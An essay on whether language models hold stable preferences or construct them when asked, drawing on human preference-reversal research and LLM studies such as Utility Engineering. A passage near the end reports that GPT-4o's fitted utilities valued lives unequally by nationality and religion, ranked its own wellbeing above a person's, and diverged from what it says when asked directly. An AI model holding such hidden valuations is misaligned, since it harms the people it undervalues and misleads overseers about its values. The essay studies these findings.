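# Are language model preferences constructed when we ask? The constructed-preference view and the idea of an underlying utility function

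## What it means for a preference to be constructed

Researchers who study the preferences of large language models usually show a model two options and record which one it picks. Many then combine thousands of picks into a single ranking. The constructed-preference view, which decision scientists have developed since the 1970s from experiments on people, gives a reason to doubt that last step. On this view, people often have no existing ranking and form a preference when asked for one, partly from features of the question.

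In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two numbers, two common first names or two invented city names. For each type of item, they tested about 200 pairs in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, making about 20,000 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, chose names that begin with a vowel over names that do not 76% of the time. But when asked "which one would you put first?", it overwhelmingly picked the name that came earlier in the alphabet. Given a hypothetical choice between Benjamin and Olivia, the model may well pick Olivia when asked "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and Benjamin when asked which it would put first. It would then be unclear which name it prefers, if either.

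Blumer and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the "prefer" question, and one of the paraphrases used "put first". A sceptic could say that the model chose Olivia under this wording because "put first" can also mean "sort". That is a good objection to this wording, and it shows how much depends on whether two questions ask for the same thing, but it doesn't explain the other results. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" was also an outlier at times, and they saw no clear reason why. In all 21 pairings they tested of a feature with a type of item, the results varied more across the 50 wordings than chance alone would explain.

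### The basic terms

A preference is a tendency to choose or rank one option over another. For example, Alice prefers apples to bananas if she tends to take the apple when offered both. The word doesn't imply feeling or consciousness, so it can apply to a program too.

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options, such as chocolate 3, apple 2 and banana 1. If only the order matters, 300, 20 and 1 would work equally well. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) explains that such a function exists for a finite list of options whenever the preferences are complete (for any two options, one is preferred or they tie) and transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). To see why transitivity is needed, suppose Alice prefers chocolate to apple, apple to banana,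 and banana to chocolate. Chocolate's number would have to be larger than apple's, apple's larger than banana's, and banana's larger than chocolate's, which is impossible.

Elicitation is the way someone asks for a preference, for example by requesting a choice, a price or a rating. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a researcher can either offer Alice the fruits in pairs or ask her to rank the whole list. A fully rational Alice would give the same ranking both ways, but real people and models probably would not, partly because both tend to favour the first and last items on a list.

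Description invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. For example, surgery should be equally attractive whether people are told that 90 of 100 patients survive the operation or that 10 of 100 die. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes an experiment by McNeil and colleagues in which people violated this requirement. They chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer on the same statistics, but the share favouring radiation was 18% when the figures counted survivors and 44% when they counted deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

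The second kind of invariance, procedure invariance, requires a person's preferences to stay in the same order when the method of asking changes. If Alice chooses the apple over the banana, she should not put a higher price on the banana. Weight works this way, since two objects come out in the same order on a pan balance, which compares them directly, and on a sliding scale, which measures each separately. Slovic (1995) makes this comparison in *The Construction of Preference* and reviews experiments in which people chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. He concludes that a person's preferences cannot be represented as maximising a single utility function unless both kinds of invariance hold.

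### Three umpires

Slovic opens his review with a 1990 passage in which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler explain the dispute with an old story about baseball umpires. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

The umpire who calls pitches as he sees them represents the view that values are like body temperature. They exist, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The umpire who calls pitches as they are represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Both are stored-ranking views, in which people already have a ranking before the question and report it when they answer. The two views differ over error. On the first, a person's answers can vary while their values stay the same, just as someone who reads a thermometer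 badly will give varying answers about a constant temperature. The umpire for whom a pitch is nothing until he calls it represents the constructed-preference view, which Tversky and Thaler thought fit the research best.

Taken literally, though, his slogan means that nothing relevant existed before the question, which is a stronger claim than most that decision scientists make. Survey researchers know of such cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the people whose ratings developers use to train models, describes them as "non-attitudes". The classic evidence is Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

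A more moderate position is that people have stable basic values but no existing ranking of specific options. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) argues that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to build specific preferences from more basic values, and they look for cues as they do so. Someone who values both safety and thrift still has to work out what that means for two particular cars. A question that draws attention to the crash tests may get a different answer from one that draws attention to the price, but neither answer is random, because the person holds both values.

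The most modest position is that people have a stored ranking only for familiar options. Slovic restricts the constructive account to choices among things that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, surgical treatments and environments. His account is consistent with a person knowing whether she prefers apples or bananas after eating both for forty years.

These positions predict different things. If nothing exists before the question, the answers should show no pattern that persists when the question is repeated. If only the ingredients are stable, the same considerations should recur while the order of particular options changes with the wording. If familiar options already have a ranking, answers about them should stay the same.

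The claim that nothing exists beforehand looks wrong for the models tested on everyday material. Blumer and colleagues found that all five of their models chose the larger of two numbers between 70% and 79% of the time. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied nine open-weight models on air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers settled quickly under repeated sampling, and the choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt did. The results on names and numbers look most like stable ingredients, since a leaning towards vowels or large numbers persists while the wording strengthens or weakens its influence. But they do not rule out a stored ranking that the wording disturbs slightly.

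Familiarity is harder to assess, because nobody knows exactly what is familiar to a model. The nearest evidence concerns facts. Chawla and colleagues asked seven models which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Three models each gave answers about the cities that fit a single ordering, and three did so for the isotopes, although isotopes are surely the more obscure subject.

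### How a language model produces a choice

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt is given to the model as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model then draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

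A forced choice, a question that allows only the answers A or B, shows this most clearly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a template that describes two states of the world, asks which the model would prefer and tells it to reply with only the letter. Suppose the weights give A a probability of 70% and B a probability of 30%. If someone asks a hundred times, about seventy answers will be A, but a single answer doesn't reveal the split. Under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token, every answer is A. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the answer can also vary because the program samples the reasoning, and the final letter depends on it.

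A language model computes every answer on the spot, so in that sense its preferences are always constructed. This is trivial, because it would be just as true of a model whose choices never changed. A pocket calculator also computes seven times eight afresh each time, with no stored table of products, but its answer doesn't depend on how the question is phrased. The same ambiguity arises in research on people. *Values and preferences*, a review article on what "constructed" means, argues that if the word means only that context affects a preference, then all preferences are constructed.

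The substantive claim is that no single ranking predicts a model's answers across equivalent ways of asking. This claim is about the pattern of choices, not the contents of the weights, and evidence can count against it. The stored-ranking view can be right even if the weights contain no list of options and scores, as long as the choices match those such a list would produce.

Next-token prediction doesn't settle whether a model's preferences depend on how the options are described. Tversky and Kahneman remark that people's preferences would stay the same across descriptions if they translated every description into one standard form before judging it. Vision does something similar, since a white circle still looks round from an angle and white in dim light. Training may teach a model to treat paraphrases alike, but the calculation starts from the exact tokens of the prompt, and no step guarantees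 that paraphrases are converted to a common form.

Much here depends on what "equivalent" means. Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as equivalent if the person deciding would, on reflection, see them as the same problem. This test is hard to apply to a model, because asking it whether two wordings mean the same thing is another elicitation, open to the same doubts. Researchers mostly rely on their own judgement, which can be wrong, as "which one would you put first?" shows. They also can't solve the problem by finding a neutral way to ask and calling its result the true preference. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the neutral context produces a distinct pattern of judgements, not the average of the others.

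### How a fixed ranking can give varying answers

Varying answers do not by themselves refute a stored ranking. A random utility model shows why. Give each option a fixed average utility. Every time the question comes up, add a random amount to each option's utility and choose whichever total is higher. If two options have nearly equal averages, the choice will flip often; if they are far apart, it will almost never flip. The ranking stays put throughout, like the temperature behind a bad thermometer. (A Thurstonian model is the version in which the random amounts follow a normal distribution.)

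A random utility model still rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The gap in average utility between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so A must beat C at least 70% of the time, provided the noise is independent and of the same kind for every option. Chawla and colleagues tested this condition on seven open-weight models with four tasks: the cities, the isotopes, jokes, and dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. In nearly every pairing of model and task, the violations were larger than a random utility model allows. The choices stayed significantly intransitive even when the wording and order of presentation were fixed.

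That is evidence against one ranking plus independent noise, and a stronger result than a change of answer between wordings. It doesn't prove that no ranking exists, because noise that affects several options together could produce similar patterns, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. They also fitted a model that allows several rankings at once, and in nine of the 28 pairings a single ranking received all or nearly all the weight. One of the nine was Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, where it fairly consistently spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. A departure from a single ranking can be statistically certain but too small to matter much for prediction.

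The opposite mistake is to read every split as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a human rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A if the contexts bring out different legitimate considerations. But they point out that a random utility model cannot distinguish this rater from one who has no preference, or from one whose answers depend on surface wording or the order of the options.

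A language model's choice can depend on the order in which the options are listed. In experiments by Blumer and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed name 82% of the time. *Utility Engineering* presents each pair in both orders and pools the answers into one probability, so that this kind of bias doesn't favour either option. But a model that always picked the first-listed option would then score 50%, the same as an indifferent model. Researchers have to look at the results for each order separately to distinguish the two.

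## The gambling experiments behind the view

Much of the early evidence for constructed preferences comes from experiments that use bets to test procedure invariance. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) designed pairs of bets for which they expected people to choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

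In one pair, counting 100 of the experiment's points as a dollar, the safer bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1/36 chance of losing 1 dollar. The riskier bet gave an 11/36 chance of winning 16 dollars and a 25/36 chance of losing 1.50. The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays, found by multiplying each amount by its probability and adding up:

- Safer bet: (35/36 × 4) − (1/36 × 1) = 139/36, or about 3.86 dollars
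- Riskier bet: (11/36 × 16) − (25/36 × 1.50) = 138.5/36, or about 3.85 dollars

The two bets pay almost the same on average. Alice might still prefer one, perhaps because she dislikes risk or likes the thought of winning 16 dollars. But she should put the higher price on whichever bet she prefers.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six pairs of this kind. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safer bet 51% of the time but priced the riskier bet higher 88% of the time. When students had chosen the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher in 83% of cases. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher, occurred in only 6% of cases. The students had also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. The average rating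 was 2.94, and choices they later contradicted were rated just as strongly as the others.

These students were only imagining the bets, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another experiment in which 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel. Each student chose from every pair three times and was reminded of his earlier answers before the final choice. After a student named a selling price for a bet, the wheel produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise he played it. His best strategy was to name exactly what the bet was worth to him, because a higher price could lose him a sale he would have liked and a lower one could force him to sell for too little. The students still priced the riskier bet higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one, compared with 11% for the opposite reversal.

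Someone who sticks to such a pattern can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose Alice prefers the safer bet but values it at 4 dollars and the riskier one at 8. An experimenter sells her the riskier bet for 8 dollars, lets her swap it for the safer one, and buys that back for 4. She has lost 4 dollars and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. Slovic recounts that some participants persisted in their answers and became "money pumps" of this kind. He also describes a 1973 repetition of the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the people who chose the safer bet in a typical pair put a higher price on the riskier one.

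### An attempt to make the effect disappear

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that this result threatened more than one theory of gambling, since it suggested people may not be maximising anything. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they reported experiments they had "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".

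Grether and Plott listed thirteen objections and artefacts that would make the effect irrelevant to economics. Participants might not have tried hard, so the researchers paid some of them according to their results. People who had just won money might have taken more risks, and the order of the tasks might have mattered, so the researchers controlled for both. They let participants say they were indifferent, in case the forced choices had concealed ties. They also tested whether people were bargaining, since sellers habitually ask for more than a thing is worth to them. Participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, so this time economists ran the study.

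The reversals remained. Among participants who chose the safer bet, 56% of those without special incentives priced the riskier one higher, and real incentives raised the figure to 70%. Economists later tried larger payoffs, bets with clearly different expected values, and cash laid out on the desk in front of participants. Displaying the cash lowered the rate somewhat, but many reversals remained in every case.

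The bargaining objection is partly right. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 66 students for the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the least they would sell it for. Reversals in the expected direction fell to 51%, and opposite reversals rose to 27%. On average, sellers had priced the riskier bets $3.56 above expected value, while buyers priced them 4 cents below it. Asking for selling prices therefore accounts for some of the effect, but 46 of the 66 buyers still reversed more often in the expected direction than in the opposite one.

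### How the question could shape the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the reversals from a guess about how people set prices. Someone pricing the riskier bet starts from the 16-dollar prize and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss. People tend to adjust too little, so the price stays too high. This has little effect on the price of the safer bet, because its 4-dollar prize is close to its expected value of 3.86 dollars. People choosing between the two bets have no such starting point.

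In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) developed this into scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute counts for more when it is on the same scale as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize gets more weight in pricing than in choosing. This is a case of contingent weighting, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the form of the question.

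An example with invented scores shows how this can reverse a preference. Alice rates the safer bet 10 for its odds and 3 for its prize, and the riskier bet 3 for its odds and 10 for its prize. If she gives the odds a weight of 0.6 and the prize 0.4 when choosing, the safer bet scores 7.2 and the riskier one 5.8. If she gives the odds 0.4 and the prize 0.6 when naming a price, the safer bet scores 5.8 and the riskier one 7.2, even though her ratings of the odds and prizes haven't changed.

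If compatibility causes the reversals, they should become rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic reports that they fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas. Reversals should also appear without gambling, as long as one attribute is an amount of money. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Given the choice, 74% took the earlier payment, yet 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one. Another team recorded how long people looked at each part of a bet on a computer screen. People who reversed spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who didn't reverse showed little difference.

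Reversals could also occur because people's choices are circular. Tversky and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding a fixed sum of cash. Suppose Alice chooses the safer bet over the riskier one but prices them at 3 and 7 dollars. The experimenter then offers her 5 dollars as an alternative to each bet. If she takes the riskier bet over the 5 dollars, and the 5 dollars over the safer bet, her choices are circular. If she takes the 5 dollars over the riskier bet, her choices are consistent, but she has accepted 5 dollars instead of a bet she priced at 7. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% came from a mismatch between prices and choices, and overpricing of the riskier bet alone explained nearly two-thirds of all reversals. Most of these people could therefore have had a consistent ranking of bets when choosing, but their prices implied a different ranking.

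Choosing may have its own bias, towards whichever attribute seems most important. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called this the prominence effect and demonstrated it in 1988 with two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. In a direct choice, 67% of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. If someone answered that the programme that saved more lives should cost 30 million dollars, and it actually cost 55 million, the researchers inferred that they would choose the cheaper one. By this method, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives. Picking the option that is best on the most important attribute is easy to do and justify, but filling in a number forces people to decide how much money a life is worth.

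Both explanations concern how much weight each attribute gets, whereas query theory concerns which considerations come to mind. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed it in 2007 to explain why people who own a mug often demand about twice as much money to give it up as other people would accept instead of receiving one. On their account, people value an object by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what is good about having the mug and what is good about having the money. They think of more reasons in answer to the first question, and those reasons make it harder to recall answers to the next. Owners begin with reasons to keep the mug, while people choosing between a mug and cash begin with reasons to take the cash.

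Johnson and colleagues had participants list their thoughts in order and scored each list from 1, when every reason for a higher value came before every reason for a lower one, to −1 for the reverse. The score is the median position of the reasons for a lower value minus that of the reasons for a higher value, doubled and divided by the total number of reasons. With two reasons for a higher value followed by two for a lower one, the medians are 1.5 and 3.5, so the score is 2 × 2 / 4 = 1. Owners averaged 0.62 and choosers 0.26. When the researchers told people to consider the questions in the opposite of their usual order, the gap in value between owners and choosers shrank or vanished. Changing the order therefore changed the price, so query theory does more than describe what people wrote down.

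### Whether experience uncovers a preference or creates one

Plott, who had failed to remove the reversals in 1979, later proposed an explanation that keeps the idea of a stored ranking. His discovered preference hypothesis (1996) holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback before they can act on them. On this view, early answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and the inconsistencies should fade as people learn what they want.

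Market experiments give him some support. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu, and separately Cox and Grether, eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) are more cautious and credit Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, with reducing them. Either result is hard to interpret, because someone who loses money every time her prices contradict her choices will learn to make them agree by changing the prices, the choices or both. We can't infer from her later consistency which ranking she had at the start, or whether she had one.

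In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a position between the two camps, arguing that people construct preferences in an unfamiliar area and come to have stable ones as they gain experience. A first-time parent may not know whether a heavy pushchair is better because it is sturdy or worse because it is hard to steer, but will know after pushing one up a hill. In one study, 39 students made twelve choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens used. The share of choices that contradicted the final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second.

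That is an improvement from a low starting point, since picking at random from three ovens would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, which could by itself make them agree better. The students became quicker and more certain over time, but greater certainty doesn't necessarily mean greater consistency. In another study, 84 students chose between unpleasant noises. Those who had practised on easy choices, where one noise was plainly the better deal, expressed much stronger preferences than those who had practised on hard ones, but were no more consistent.

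In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed how people's valuations can be consistent without an existing preference to discover. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number and say whether they would pay that many dollars for each of six products. The students then stated the most they would pay, in a procedure that could lead to a real purchase. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered 56 dollars on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered 16. The arbitrary digits changed how much students offered, but they still ranked similar products sensibly, with more than 95% offering more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines than for the other.

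Because the students might have treated the digits as a hint about what keyboards cost, the researchers also tested something with no market price, an irritating sound played through headphones. They first asked some people whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, and asked others the same question about 50 cents. The 50-cent group then demanded about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group about 40. Both groups asked for more money when the sound lasted longer, so someone who saw only one group's answers could easily conclude that these people had known all along what a minute of noise was worth to them. The size of the effect is in some doubt, because Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated this kind of experiment and found much weaker effects of the anchor.

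This makes Plott's hypothesis hard to test by looking for stability, because a person who discovers her preference and a person who invents one and sticks to it will both give consistent answers from then on. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to start similar people from different arbitrary points and see whether their answers converge with experience.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, offered a different defence of existing preferences in 2008. He argued that context matters in experiments on construction because they mostly ask people to trade off attributes they can't easily judge. In his view, people also have inherent preferences, which exist before they encounter the thing and aren't created by the context of the question. Someone who has never tasted coriander leaf may already be disposed to hate it. If you ask her to price a bunch, her answer will depend on the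 wording, but her reaction to the first mouthful probably won't. This fairly limits what the gambling experiments can show, since their participants mostly judged descriptions of bets. But a disposition to like or dislike things on experiencing them is less than a ranking that people can consult when a researcher asks them to choose or name a price.

### What noise alone can explain

The replies so far rest on the premise that prices and choices really do differ. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) question whether the usual experiments show this, because people make random errors in both tasks and the errors may be larger in one than in the other.

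For example, suppose everyone prefers the riskier bet, but people mistakenly choose the safer one 45% of the time and mistakenly price it higher only 12% of the time. Then 40% of them will choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher, while only about 7% will do the opposite. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the figures were 42.5% and 3%. A single stable preference can therefore produce the lopsided pattern that seemed to rule out carelessness, provided people are more careless in one task than in the other. The students felt strongly about their choices, but that is only weak evidence against this explanation, because certainty was a poor predictor of consistency in Hoeffler and Ariely's study.

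Researchers have usually tested for stable preferences by checking whether the share of people who choose the safer bet equals the share who price it higher. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this test is right only if the noise is the same in both tasks. If the noise is just symmetric, meaning that errors in either direction are equally likely, someone who prefers the safer bet will choose it more than half the time and price it higher more than half the time, but the two rates can differ. The same holds for a group if people's preferences are also spread symmetrically around an average and don't depend on how noisy their answers are. Stable preferences then require only that both shares lie on the same side of 50%.

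They applied both tests to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues.

| Test of stable preferences | Earlier experiments that fail it | Recent experiments that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| The two shares are equal | 67% | 55% |
| The two shares are on the same side of 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is symmetric, with no other assumption | 3% | 0% |

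Most of the famous evidence no longer holds under the weaker assumptions, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's own results show. In their three experiments, students chose the safer bet 51%, 53% and 57% of the time, and priced the riskier bet higher 88%, 61% and 70% of the time. Choices favored the safer bet and prices favored the riskier one in every experiment, but the majorities for the safer bet are so small that some could be due to chance, particularly with only 14 students playing for money.

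Passing such a lenient test is weak evidence for stable preferences, however, because the same-side rule permits half of all possible combinations of the two shares. A sharper test needs each person's choice and price together, which the McGranaghan data contain. If everyone who priced a lottery at exactly the sure amount on offer had priced it accurately, about half of them should take the money. When that amount is lower than most people's valuation, some of them will have named it by mistake and really value the lottery more, so fewer than half should take the money. In fact, 55% did.

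O'Donoghue and colleagues then assumed that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, and estimated the average value of each lottery separately from choices and from valuations. They could do this for 84 groups of experiments, with about 815 people in each. The two averages differed significantly in 77% of the groups under one method of estimation and 82% under another. If the statistical assumptions hold, noise alone does not explain the difference between choosing and pricing. But the assumptions may not hold, because the valuations were visibly lopsided, with the typical answer 2.77 dollars above the average. The significant differences could therefore reflect the shape of the data rather than unstable preferences.

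The old finding that people are more cautious when they choose than when they name a price also holds for only about half the groups in the new estimates. People were more cautious in choosing when they compared a sure amount with a lottery that had two possible outcomes, but more cautious in pricing when the lottery had three. The simple explanation that prizes dominate the prices people name would need some addition to account for this.

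Other tests avoid the problem because they don't compare error-prone choices with less error-prone prices. In the anchoring experiments, everyone answered the same question about the same keyboard. Random error can scatter individual prices, but it can't make people with high social security numbers pay more on average. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues changed only the order in which people considered questions about a mug, and noise that averages out to zero wouldn't make the price depend on that order.

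An underused result in Lichtenstein and Slovic's paper is also hard to explain by noise. Across the 49 pairs of bets in their buying experiment, the difference between the two possible losses had a correlation of 0.82 with how many students chose the safer bet, but no effect on which bet they priced higher. The ratio of the prizes had a correlation of 0.55 with how many students priced the riskier bet higher, but practically none (−0.03) with their choices. If both answers came from one underlying value, anything that raised a bet's value should have made students choose it more often and price it higher, even if the effect was weaker in the noisier task. Neither task can be the noisier one here, since the answers in each varied with an attribute that had little or no effect in the other.

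The newer data also count against the claim that people have no underlying values before they are asked. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated the correlation between the values underlying people's choices and those underlying the prices they gave. For the middle half of the groups, the estimates ranged from 0.31 to 0.42, and these are lower limits because noise hides part of any agreement. People who valued a lottery highly in one task tended to value it highly in the other, which would not happen if they formed their values from scratch for each question.

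## A utility function fitted to language model choices

The best evidence that language models have a stored ranking comes from *Utility Engineering*, a February 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety. They fitted a utility function to the choices of each of 23 models and used it to predict that model's further choices.

### From choices to numbers

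The researchers began with 500 short descriptions of possible events, from personal ones, like receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, to global ones, like a 10% fall in poverty or a devastating asteroid strike. A program gave models forced choices between pairs of events, asking each question ten times with the events in each order. If a model picked the kayak in 15 of the 20 answers, the researchers recorded a 75% preference for the kayak.

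Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so the program asks about only some of them. The default in *Utility Engineering* is 2N log₂(N) pairs for N outcomes, or about 9,000 here, which is 7% of the total. The program starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fits a utility function to the answers. It then asks about pairs whose fitted utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, and fits the function again. Chess organisers similarly pair players with similar scores, because a game between a champion and a beginner reveals little.

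The fitted function is a Thurstonian model. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, which measures how much its utility varies from one question to the next. The model then predicts the probability of choosing A over B:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. If the two utilities vary independently, their difference is also normally distributed, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². The formula then gives the probability that this difference is above zero.

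Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1, a coffee mug has 0, and both have a spread of 1. The difference in averages is 1 and √(1² + 1²) is about 1.41, so the predicted probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(1/1.41), or about 76%. If both spreads were 2, it would be about 64%. The fitting program adjusts the averages and spreads of all 500 outcomes until the predicted percentages match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

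### How well the function predicts choices

To test for transitivity, the researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. The largest models formed cycles less than 1% of the time. If a coin toss decided each preference, a quarter of the sets would form cycles, since two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because cycles are most likely among options of similar value, and a random set of three will often include options as far apart in value as a mug and an asteroid strike. Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test, which also accounts for the sizes of the choice probabilities, and found widespread violations.

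The researchers also kept some pairs out of the fitting and checked whether the model usually chose the option with the higher fitted utility. According to *Utility Engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-4o did so for 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that chose at random. This percentage tended to be higher for models that scored better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

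More capable models were also more decisive. GPT-4o gave its more common answer about a pair 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.7% for the random chooser, whose score was above 50% because twenty coin tosses rarely split evenly. The researchers treat decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. This uses the term loosely, because completeness allows ties, so an indifferent model can also have complete preferences.

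Some tests included lotteries as well as certain outcomes, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The expected utility property requires a lottery's utility to equal the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If 100 dollars has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, the lottery should have a utility of 1. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to depart less from this rule, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was weaker, at −0.68, when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for example by judging which Democrat would be president if a Democrat won in 2028.

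In another test, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and separately used forced choices to fit utilities to the possible answers. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some of the paper's best evidence for a stored ranking, because the ranking from forced choices predicted answers in another format, though it failed to predict a sizeable minority of them. We can't compare the 60% figure directly with 92%, since naming the best of many paintings is harder than picking the better of two.

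Rewording the forced choice had little effect on the fitted averages of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, asked which option the model would "select", and changed the labels A and B to Red and Blue or One and Two. In every case, the new averages correlated strongly with the original ones. But a correlation can be high even if a few options change a lot, and stretching or compressing the whole scale doesn't affect it.

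### Ten lives for one

Those changes matter for the paper's most widely discussed results, its exchange rates. The researchers asked about different quantities of a good, such as the number of people from a country saved from a terminal illness, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The logarithm means that going from 10 to 100 lives adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. They could compare the curves for two goods to work out how much of one had the same utility as a given amount of the other.

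In the utility function fitted to GPT-4o's choices, roughly ten American lives were equal in value to one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives to one atheist life. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a later exercise by Arctotherium using a similar method, gives the original ratio between Nigerian and American lives as about 20 to 1. The function also ranked GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

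Small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates. Suppose the curves for two countries both have a slope of a = 0.2, and one is 0.46 higher than the other. One life from the higher country then has the same utility as e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten, lives from the lower one. If the gap were 0.23, the number would be about three. On a utility scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3, a change of 0.23 for one country would hardly affect the correlation between two sets of utilities, but it would cut the exchange rate by two-thirds. The wording checks are therefore better evidence for a stable ranking than for stable exchange rates.

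It is also unclear what the model is choosing between. It is asked which state of the world it would prefer, but isn't told that the people in the other option will die. Someone might prefer the news that a patient in a poor country has recovered because it suggests that hospitals there are improving, not because they value that patient's life more. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers replied that they had added "who would otherwise die" to guard against this explanation, and that the size of the effects hardly changed.

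*Utility Engineering* notes that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly, and treats the exchange rates as evidence of implicit values that direct questions miss. But direct questions and forced choices are both ways of eliciting a preference. If they give different answers, procedure invariance has failed, and it takes further argument to show that the forced choices reveal the real values.

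### Utilities inside the network

As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave three models of different sizes one outcome at a time. They then estimated the average and spread of the outcome's utility with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations. They chose the weights so that the estimates matched the model's recorded choices, and tested how well the estimates predicted other choices.

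The predictions were close to chance for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They were nearly as accurate as those of the ordinary fitted function for Llama 3.3 70B, which is about seventy times larger. The larger model's activations for a single outcome therefore contain information about how the model will choose between that outcome and others, even when the text mentions no other outcome. This is what we would expect if the model gave each outcome a score and then compared the scores.

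However, a probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's choices. The activations for "kayak" probably also reveal that a kayak is a boat, but the model may not use this fact when choosing between a kayak and a parrot. A stronger test would be to change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the choices change as predicted.

### From a good fit to a value system

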